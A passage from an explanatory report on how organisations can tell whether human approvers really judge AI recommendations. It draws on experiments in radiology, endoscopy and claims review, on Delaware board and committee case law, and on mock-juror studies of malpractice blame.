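Forcing also failed in an experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). The 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with biased AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias's influence, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. In *AI Watchdog*'s own experiment with 150 people, warnings about manipulative chatbot advice worked no better when participants also had to write a reply.

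*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) had a more favourable result. It tested explanations that left part of the solution for the reader to work out. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance. But according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing the complete solution worked even better. That fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a full route made the AI's mistake easy to see.

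In radiology, some studies have readers examine a scan alone before the AI marks appear, and others show the marks from the start. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, combined seven studies of lung nodules on CT scans. With AI, radiologists found 39% more of the nodules, in relative terms, than they did alone. Sensitivity rose in both kinds of study:

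| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads first | 21% to 73% | 38% to 86% |
| AI marks visible from the start | 64% to 72% | 80% to 84% |

The ranges come from different readers and scans, and some of the systems predate modern AI, so the table cannot show which order is better. False alarms increased in four of the five studies that counted them. But the radiologists who read the scans first did change their answers, unlike the veterinary radiologists. This may be because a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, whereas the veterinary system named a finding and gave its confidence. One participant in the veterinary study complained of "time searching for something" that turned out not to be there.

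Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation therefore seems most likely to help when the approver can quickly check why the AI disagrees. In the heart-sound experiment, replaying an ambiguous recording gave participants little new information to help them settle the disagreement.

### Counting switches

Even when an early answer does not improve the decision, it helps an organisation see when approvers defer to the AI. If the organisation records both the early and final answers, it can count how often an approver switched and in which direction.

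*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts needed to do this. Twenty-two endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can develop into cancer, and judged whether each showed signs of cancer or its early stages. The table compares their 1,034 diagnoses without AI to their diagnoses of the same videos with AI.

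| Without AI → with AI | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 629 | 50 | 679 |
| Wrong → right | 86 | 5 | 91 |
| Right → wrong | 11 | 20 | 31 |
| Wrong → wrong | 154 | 79 | 233 |

The examiners' accuracy rose from 68.7% to 74.5%, because they switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one 91 times and from a right one to a wrong one only 31 times. In 20 cases, an examiner abandoned a correct diagnosis and adopted the AI's mistake. More often, in 154 cases, an examiner kept a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. A log of final diagnoses would not have shown either kind of error.

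A net gain in accuracy does not prove that people were judging the advice. Suppose the claims reviewer who always defers to the system is right 80% of the time alone, the system is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, she will switch from wrong to right 190 times and from right to wrong 40 times. Her accuracy will rise from 80% to 95%, even though she would defer to the system whatever the files contained.

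What exposes her is how often she switched in each kind of disagreement.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewer (invented) | 190 of 190 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 points |
| Endoscopists | 86 of 240 (36%) | 20 of 70 (29%) | 7 points |
| Spillner's participants | 48% | 34% | 14 points |

The endoscopists usually kept their own diagnosis rather than simply deferring to the AI. But they were not much better at choosing when to switch, and the seven-point difference could be due to chance, since the AI was wrong in only 70 of the disagreements. Their confidence was no guide either, because it rose on average both after switches from wrong to right and after switches from right to wrong, although the second rise was not statistically significant.

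Some of these switches would have happened without the AI. In 16 of the 122 cases where an examiner changed a diagnosis, the examiner switched away from the AI's answer, so watching a video again can itself change someone's mind. A comparison group that watched twice without AI would show how often this happens.

For numerical judgments, Green and Chen used a measure that captures partial switches:

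influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an approver first puts a borrower's risk at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%, the model's influence is 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. For participants who had not made a first estimate, Green and Chen had to substitute the average estimate of people who never saw the model, which is a poor guide to what any one person would have estimated.

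### What first answers show before the truth is known

An organisation can use first answers to calculate the reliance level γ before it knows which recommendations were wrong. γ is the share of disagreements in which the approver ends up with the AI's answer. It is 100% for the claims reviewer, and was about 34% for the endoscopists and 5% for the veterinary radiologists. Someone who has disagreed with a system 230 times and switched to its answer every time is almost certainly deferring, unless the system was right in all 230 cases. Colorado's attorney general would need this kind of evidence to challenge the claims reviewer's insurer.

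A low γ is harder to interpret. It rules out routine deference, but the approver may be ignoring good advice, as the veterinary radiologists often did.

First answers can also show that an approver was careful, as with the hospital pharmacist. If she and the colleague who never checked both had to enter a dose before seeing the system's, her two hundred figures would match it and the colleague's guesses would not. The test is weaker for yes-or-no decisions because a guess will often match. But someone who enters "pay" for every claim without reading it could still be detected, because her first answers would not vary with the files.

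### The cost of a first answer

Recording a view takes time, but how much is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues expected the AI-second workflow to be slower, but found that both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. In the studies that Singh and colleagues combined, radiologists who read first and then saw the AI's marks took an estimated 78 seconds longer per scan than without AI, with a confidence interval from 58 seconds less to 213 seconds more. When the marks were visible from the start, radiologists took an estimated 11 seconds less than without AI, with an interval from about eight minutes less to about eight minutes more.

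For someone with 300 cases a day, an extra 78 seconds on each would add six and a half hours. Asking for a first answer on a random tenth of the cases would add 39 minutes and still produce 30 pairs of answers a day. The approver should not know in advance which cases will be sampled. She may still take more care over those cases than over the rest, so the sample could make her look more careful than she usually is.

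People also dislike the procedure. The veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, against 36% in the AI-first group, though the difference was not statistically significant. An organisation that requires people to answer first may therefore have to watch for approvers who enter a careless answer just to reach the recommendation. But Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular unaided diagnoses may help physicians keep their skills.

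In some kinds of sign-off, the reviewer cannot practically form a view before seeing the recommendation. A developer reviewing code that a model wrote would have to write the program herself to have her own answer, although she could list beforehand what the code must do. In other cases, reviewers can infer the recommendation from the fact that a case was sent to them. Cigna's medical directors received claims that the software had already failed to match, so a doctor knew the proposed answer before opening a claim. Hiding the word "deny" from the screen would not have helped unless the company also mixed in claims that the system was ready to pay and asked the doctors to decide those too.

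## Questions asked and reasons written down

An approver's first answer shows what she thought before seeing the recommendation, but not why. Many sign-off systems include a comment box where she can explain her decision, and boards keep minutes. Such a record is evidence of judgment only if it would have been hard to write without judging the case.

### Minutes as evidence

Shareholders who suspect that a Delaware board was careless can ask to see its minutes before they sue. Section 220 of the state's corporate code gives them that right if they have a proper purpose.

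A gap in the minutes can count against directors in court. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. The minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because, at that early stage, it could fairly infer that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

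Judges also consider when the directors approved the minutes. In a 2007 case about the sale of Netsmart Technologies, a software company, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine criticised the directors for approving the minutes of many meetings in one batch after shareholders had sued.

An entry in the minutes proves less than a missing one. Most minutes are short summaries, and "the directors discussed the matter at length" is as easy to write after a poor discussion as after a good one. Trans Union's minutes recorded a long discussion before the January 1981 vote, though the vote was close to a rubber stamp.

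### Boards that nearly always approve

Some minutes are much more detailed. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. These minutes recorded what each person said at 402 board and committee meetings, covering a year at each company. The table gives averages across the companies.

| What happened | How often |
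|---|---|
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% of issues |
| The board made a small change to the proposal | 4.7% of issues |
| The board took an active part in working out what to do | 3.4% of issues |
| The vote went partly or wholly against the chief executive | 2.5% of decisions |
| The directors did not vote unanimously | 3.3% of decisions |
| The board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |

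In 63% of meetings, these boards requested information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. A log of votes would still make them look like rubber stamps, because they backed management 97.5% of the time. Directors often disagreed during the discussion, but those in the minority then voted with the rest.

Two of the companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. At one, a director asked how the cost of new employees compared with that of existing ones. The chief executive gave a total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. At the other, the directors received a detailed cost breakdown but still wanted to know who would qualify and which professions the company would hire from. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after discussing the answers.

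The second board withheld approval until it had an answer that could have changed its decision. Comparing the votes or counting the questions would show little difference between the boards, since both asked about costs and voted yes.

Boards can also give way after raising a good objection. At two companies, directors thought the proposed budget needed large cuts. One board had its chief executive write a new budget. The other backed down when its chief executive said he saw their intervention as close to a vote of no confidence. Full minutes show that the second board's directors had their own view, but that it did not affect the outcome.

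Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach did not assess whether the proposals were good, so nobody can calculate these boards' catch rates. The share of issues on which a board asked for more information ranged from 1% to 21% between companies. The board at the top of that range may have been the most careful, or it may have had the worst briefings. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how much more often the board questioned bad proposals than good ones. The same comparison distinguishes an approver who judges proposals from one who rejects them at random. The sample is also small, the companies are government-controlled, and the data cover only what people said in the room.

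A claims system can also log a reviewer's questions, but only if it lets her ask them. If her only options are "approve" and "reject", she cannot request missing doctor's notes, so the lack of logged questions is not evidence of how she reviewed the claim.

### Expecting to explain a decision

Organisations can warn approvers that they may have to justify a decision, make them write reasons before deciding, or make them write reasons afterwards. People often call all three "accountability", but they affect approvers differently.

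The best-known experiments on people who expect to have to justify their decisions used a simulated flight task. A computer aid told students when to press certain buttons, and gauges on the same screen let them check it. In one version, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, students knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. On average, they still followed 3.9 of six wrong instructions and missed 2.4 of six events that the aid failed to announce. Students working without the aid missed an average of 0.2 of the same events.

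Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Students held accountable for narrower parts of the job, such as speed, did not show the same benefit. Cigna's monthly scorecard of cases handled therefore seems a poor way to encourage checking.

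Imposing accountability was less successful with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots similar problems in a simulator and found that it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that finding came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

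*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before deciding and do not know what their audience thinks. People who know what the audience wants can simply prepare a defence of that answer. A claims reviewer usually knows her manager's view, because the manager chose the system and wants claims processed quickly.

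The effect of accountability also depends on whether people are judged on their results or their reasoning. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people judged on accuracy made more accurate forecasts than people judged on how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. The second group was better at sharing useful knowledge. An approver who expects an auditor to grade only her notes may likewise put more effort into the notes than into the decision.

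### Answering a question before approving

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a question asked just before approval helps people find errors. Their 214 online participants reviewed five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, such as an analysis of product reviews, each with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

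Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. One group then clicked "proceed". A second group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A third picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth group answered both questions. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

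People who answered the assumptions question missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no question. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question than for asking a question at all. The people who answered no question also had to write feedback, so the experiment did not test whether writing down reasons helps.

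An appendix to the paper appears to contradict the main result. After a statistical model adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the groups' ranking by accuracy is reversed.

| Question | Participants | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Accuracy if the model predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| What if | 50 | 58% | 42% |
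| Both | 59 | 42% | 58% |

The most likely explanation is that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. That would also explain why the tasks with errors are harder in the main results but easier in the appendix. If so, the last column is right and the assumptions question may have helped a good deal. But Ghosh and colleagues do not mention a mix-up and describe the two sets of results as consistent, so the figures need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

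Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but the group given both did not catch significantly more errors than any other group.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they worked. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. The assumptions question prompted this participant to go back to a step in the plan, which turned out to assume information that the source document did not contain. The interviews suggest that a question can help by giving the reviewer somewhere specific to look.

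A 2016 trial of antibiotic prescribing by Daniella Meeker, Jason Doctor and colleagues provides stronger evidence that writing down a reason can change professional decisions. At some practices, software prompted clinicians to justify any antibiotic they were about to prescribe for a respiratory infection, and the justification went into the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing at these practices fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% at practices with none of the trial's interventions, so the researchers attributed about seven percentage points of the drop to the request for a reason.

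That trial did not involve approving an AI's advice, and the clinicians had to write a justification only if they prescribed the drug. Not prescribing it required no writing and was usually the right choice for those patients.

### Reasons for saying yes

Many sign-off systems prompt approvers for a reason only when they reject a recommendation. This discourages rejection even when the recommendation is wrong, much as the antibiotic prompt discouraged prescribing. Extra effort had the same effect in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite.

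Asking for a reason every time would remove that bias but take far longer. Approver B, who accepted 951 of 1,000 recommendations, would spend nearly eight hours on approval notes if each took 30 seconds. Notes on a random 5% of approvals would take about 24 minutes. As with first answers, the software should select the cases without warning and prompt her for a note before she approves.

An organisation could also assign someone to argue against the recommendation. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person playing devil's advocate stimulated fewer original thoughts in a group than someone who really disagreed. A language model can play the part cheaply. In an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues (2024), groups made decisions with advice from one AI while a language model argued against it. The results suggested that these objections could help groups rely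 on the advice more appropriately.

If a critic objects to every recommendation, the fact that it objected doesn't help the approver tell which ones are wrong. Its objections can still help if they are easy to check. For example, if the critic says "The March blood test contradicts this", the approver can look up the test result. She can't do that with a vague objection such as "the patient's history may be more complex".

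### Reasons people invent afterwards

People can sincerely explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they usually explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

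Participants who were handed a photograph they had not chosen explained why they had picked it, and their explanations were about as specific and confident as those for their real choices. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any.

Choosing between two strangers' faces matters much less than denying a medical claim, and a claims reviewer may remember her decision better. But Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect with moral opinions. They secretly reversed the wording of two statements that people had just rated, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. Many then argued for the opposite of their original view.

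A fluent explanation written after an approval is weak evidence of how the approver decided. Even an honest approver may read the file for the first time while writing the explanation, find support for the decision she has already made, and mistake that support for her original reason.

### When the AI drafts the reasons

If the AI also drafts the approver's reasons, a well-written note is no longer evidence even that she can defend the decision, because it will look the same whether she checked the case or clicked "accept". If the AI misread the case when making its recommendation, it may also repeat the mistake in the draft. The written reasons in Wingate's July 2025 order, which a clerk had drafted with AI, were specific but referred to people who had no part in the case.

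Drafting help can also change what people think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These participants wrote more in favour of that side and also moved towards it in a survey afterwards. An approver who starts with doubts and then edits an AI's case for approval may end up more convinced without looking at any more evidence.

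The assumptions question in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment had a milder form of this problem. GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice answers, so participants could pick an assumption without thinking of one themselves, though they could also type their own.

It is safer for the approver to write the decisive fact herself and then let the AI tidy the wording. The software should keep her original text, because an auditor cannot tell from the polished version which parts the approver wrote.

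### Making directors document their engagement

Montagnani and Passador propose a "BJR 2.0", named after the business judgment rule, under which directors would earn legal protection by showing that they engaged with the AI they used. According to Board Agenda, it would protect only directors who question algorithmic tools critically, demand traceability and "document the rationale for relying on machine-generated insights". Directors would have to know what to ask and how to interpret the answers, but they would not have to learn to code.

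Montagnani and Passador argue for the change on the grounds that courts defer to directors because the directors, even when wrong, made the decision themselves. If a board adopts the output of a system it neither understands nor questions, they argue, deference protects "abdication" instead of discretion. Their proposal would also reverse Delaware's presumption by requiring directors to show that they were informed.

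That would give boards a strong reason to produce paperwork. A law firm could supply a standard memo stating that the directors had questioned the model's assumptions, considered its limits and found its output reasonable, and a board could attach it to every decision. Montagnani and Passador see this danger in the EU's AI Act. They use the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification" and warn that checklists and audit trails can satisfy regulators without anyone exercising judgment. The same objection applies to the record they want directors to keep.

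Oversight has to be substantive and specific to its context as well as traceable, but a judge would still need a way to recognise such oversight from the written record. One approach is to ask whether the board could have written the same memo about a different decision. If it could, the memo shows little about how the board made this one.

### What a useful reason contains

In this invented example, an AI recommends denying payment for a blood test because the patient had no earlier deficiency. The reviewer agrees and has to write a reason.

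| Note | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Reviewed and agreed." | Almost nothing |
| "No earlier deficiency, so the test was unnecessary." | Someone copied or read the AI's explanation |
| "The March result was normal." (The AI's output does not mention it.) | Someone opened the patient's record |
| "An earlier low result or symptoms would justify the test. The March result was normal, and the notes for April to June list no symptoms." | The reviewer knew what could change the verdict and looked for it |

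The last two notes contain facts that the reviewer could not have taken from the AI's output, and an auditor can check those facts against the record. Notes like these also help careful approvers when all the AI's recommendations are correct. The hospital pharmacist had no errors to write down, but she could have noted the kidney result behind each dose. Her colleague would at least have had to open the files to write the same notes.

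A fact cited in an approver's note, like a document they opened, may have played no part in the decision. The man who said he chose a photograph for the woman's earrings accurately described the photograph in his hand, but he had chosen a different one. A note is better evidence if the approver wrote it before approving and if the fact it cites would have been different had the recommendation been wrong. A patient's date of birth is specific to the case and absent from the AI's explanation, but it would be the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

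If approvers must cite a fact from the record, some will copy the first number they see. A question about what would have changed the verdict is harder to answer by copying, though an AI could draft a plausible answer to that too.

An organisation can test whether such notes predict judgment by collecting notes on sound recommendations, having someone score them without knowing who wrote them, and checking whether the reviewers with the best notes catch more errors in other cases. Ghosh and colleagues collected suitable material, because each participant wrote feedback on two sound plans and three faulty ones. However, they scored the feedback only on whether participants correctly identified an error or its absence, so their results do not show whether participants who cited facts from the source documents on the sound plans were also better at finding the errors in the faulty ones.

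## Competence, authority and the cost of saying no

A reviewer can find the decisive fact in a file, write it down and still approve a wrong recommendation. She may not know enough to understand the fact, or she may understand it but decide that refusing would do her too much harm. The second problem has long been familiar in corporate law, because directors sometimes have to decide whether to approve a deal with the shareholder who controls their company.

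### A committee asked only to evaluate

Boards usually give a deal with a controlling shareholder to a special committee of directors who have no stake in it. In Delaware, the committee's approval helps the controlling shareholder in court only if its members are independent and have real power to reject the deal. For the strongest protection, the Delaware Supreme Court required in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp.* (2014) that the committee be free to choose its own advisers and to say no.

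In *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2011), Leo Strine, by then Delaware's Chancellor, ruled on a committee that had almost every other advantage. Grupo México controlled Southern Peru, a nearly debt-free mining company listed in New York. In 2004, Grupo México proposed that Southern Peru buy its stake in Minera México, a private mining company that was short of cash, for about $3.1 billion in Southern Peru shares. The committee's four members included a former merger lawyer, an economist with a doctorate in finance and the co-founder of an investment bank. They hired Goldman Sachs, a leading law firm and a mining consultant, and spent eight months on the proposal. Trans Union's directors had far less time, information and advice.

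But the board had asked the committee only "to evaluate" the deal, and had not expressly allowed it to negotiate or look for alternatives. In June, Goldman reported that Southern Peru would give up shares worth $3.1 billion for a company worth no more than $1.7 billion. Later that month it used cash-flow forecasts to value Southern Peru itself at $2.06 billion, although the stock market valued the company at $3.19 billion. If Southern Peru's shares were worth that much less than their market price, the exchange looked fairer. A committee member testified that the new figures had "somewhat comforted" his colleagues. Strine objected that the company could have sold the shares for cash at the market price.

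In July the committee offered shares worth about $2.1 billion. In October it approved a deal worth $3.1 billion, and by the time the deal closed, the shares Southern Peru handed over had risen to $3.75 billion. The committee could have withdrawn its recommendation before the closing, but Strine found no evidence that it seriously considered doing so. He ruled that the deal was unfair. He awarded $1.26 billion in damages, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2011). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2012, according to Potter Anderson's *Americas Min. Corp. v. Theriault*.

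The members knew about the problem because their own bank had estimated its size, and they were free to refuse the deal. Strine thought they had fallen into a "controlled mindset," in which they saw only two options, accepting the controller's deal in some form or rejecting it, and so looked for ways to justify the deal. A claims reviewer who can only click "approve" or "reject" has the same two options.

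One member also worked for the owners of a large shareholder that wanted to sell its stake. Strine concluded that this interest had made the member less effective, but did not find that he had acted in bad faith. None of the four members had to pay anything, because the company's charter protected them and nobody had produced evidence of disloyalty.

### Power on paper and power in use

Delaware judges can check a committee's power by reading its mandate or by examining what it did. In *Kahn v. Tremont* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court looked at the committee's conduct, asking whether it had "exercised real bargaining power." The members had past business ties to the controlling shareholder, their advisers had links to him, and only one member attended all four meetings.

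Strine applied this test to Southern Peru but disliked it. A judge can establish a committee's independence and formal powers early in a case, but usually learns how well it negotiated only at trial. By then the judge is also finding out whether the deal was fair and no longer needs indirect evidence. An auditor of human sign-off on AI recommendations faces much the same choice. A job description shows whether an approver is allowed to refuse, but not whether she refuses when she should. Her catch rate measures that, and an auditor who knows it hardly needs the job description.

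Delaware's legislature has since amended the state's code to move towards the paper test (Mayer Brown, 2025). The code now protects most deals with a controlling shareholder if a committee approves them in good faith and without gross negligence, knows the material facts, and has express authority to negotiate and to reject. Southern Peru's committee would have failed because its mandate didn't give it that authority. The board could have fixed that by adding a line to its resolution, but this might not have changed how the members thought.

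The new law is also more lenient about conflicts of interest. The Delaware Supreme Court (2024) had required every committee member to be independent of the controlling shareholder. Under the amended statute, the board must determine that each member is disinterested, but the approval can apparently stand even if the board was wrong about one of them, as long as most of the disinterested members voted for the deal.

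### Whether training helps people find errors

The Southern Peru committee recognised the bad price and approved it anyway, but many people who approve AI recommendations don't recognise the error in the first place. Organisations often respond with training, which did not eliminate the problem in a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had received 20 hours of training in using AI, yet those who saw some wrong suggestions scored 11.6 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only accurate ones.

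That gap is averaged over all the cases, although only half of them came with a flawed suggestion. If both groups did equally well on the other half, the wrong suggestions lowered scores by about 23 points where they appeared. Because everyone was trained, the trial can't show how much the training helped. Without the training, the physicians might have done even worse.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and not others, then compared them on the simulated flight task from their accountability research. The trained participants followed wrong advice less often, but they were no better at noticing problems that the automated aid did not flag.

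In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey compared two ways of preparing people to supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Some participants were only told that the aid could fail, while others saw it fail during training. Those who had seen failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. This suggests that practice with real mistakes prepares people better than a warning does. The study used simple automation, so researchers need to repeat it with professionals and current AI systems.

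Long experience of a subject seems to protect people from wrong suggestions better than a short course does, though such suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study. Experience may also not transfer to a new kind of review. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents to write code, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, even though tests can miss bugs that nobody thought to check for. The interviews can't show how many bugs the developers missed, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers.

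### Whether using AI erodes the skill to check it

A competent approver may not stay competent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who let a system do the work get less practice at finding evidence and doubting conclusions, and they lose track of the details they would need to intervene. People who start with AI may never learn the job well enough to check it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine becomes more capable.

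Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals may also make the AI itself worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, so approving a system's mistakes could reinforce them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, maintain their skills in the underlying work and add deliberate pauses to the software.

Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence they cite concerns over-reliance, developers' accounts of their own boredom, or brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. None of this directly measures a loss of skill, which would require comparing how well people work without AI before and after they get used to it.

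The best-known study to do so, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In the three months before the system arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

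Nobody randomly assigned the endoscopists to use AI, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have fallen into the habit of waiting for the system to mark a polyp and looked less carefully when it was off. The result for the patient is the same, but a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

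Research on pilots suggests which skills fade first. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of its automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft mostly well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position and recognising a failed instrument, which are more like an approver's work than manual flying is.

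These findings make Mitchell and colleagues' argument plausible, but they don't show how fast approvers lose the ability to find an AI system's mistakes. An organisation could find out by giving its approvers a set of cases to judge without AI when they start, and comparable sets every few months.

### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's finding, she sends the patient for a biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI was right.

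This fear has some basis. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on experiments with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who had published the main results in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 1,334 members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table combines the figures given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

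| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In every version, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. But participants blamed the radiologist less when the AI had also made the mistake than when the radiologist had overruled its correct flag. A radiologist who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would therefore have a reason to agree with the AI.

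Telling participants about false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case, perhaps because it reminded them that dismissing a flag is often right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect." In the cancer case, the same information reduced blame by only 5.6 points, which could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

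Unlike real jurors, the participants read a short description and answered alone, without hearing experts or deliberating. The experiment also left out radiologists who accept a false positive from the AI and order an unnecessary test. Bernstein worries that doctors will order too many follow-up scans to protect themselves, but these experiments measured how jurors assign blame, not what doctors do.

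In signal detection theory, fear of blame would raise an approver's criterion for rejecting a recommendation. If Approver B's criterion rose from about 0.9 to 1.4 while her competence, meaning her ability to tell good recommendations from bad, stayed the same, she would catch about 20 errors instead of 30 and wrongly reject about five sound recommendations instead of 19.

### Disagreement that costs less

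Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's working method affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's output visible, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

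The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist was wrong both times, but participants still gave the radiologist credit for reading twice. This could encourage hospitals to adopt the AI-second workflow, which also leaves a record of radiologists' first answers. However, according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

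Disagreeing with AI advice also counted against doctors in an experiment about treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

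| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Non-standard dose, as AI advised | Non-standard dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that rejecting standard advice looked less reasonable than accepting it, while rejecting non-standard advice looked no more or less reasonable than accepting it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives a non-standard dose, so the lower rating could reflect the disagreement, the dose or both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. Among the Americans, disagreement lowered the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, the drop was clear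 only for the non-standard dose.

Every average was still above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally considered even the least popular decision reasonable. The penalty for disagreeing seems real but modest, and a doctor who has good evidence and chooses the standard treatment has less reason to worry than the headlines suggest.

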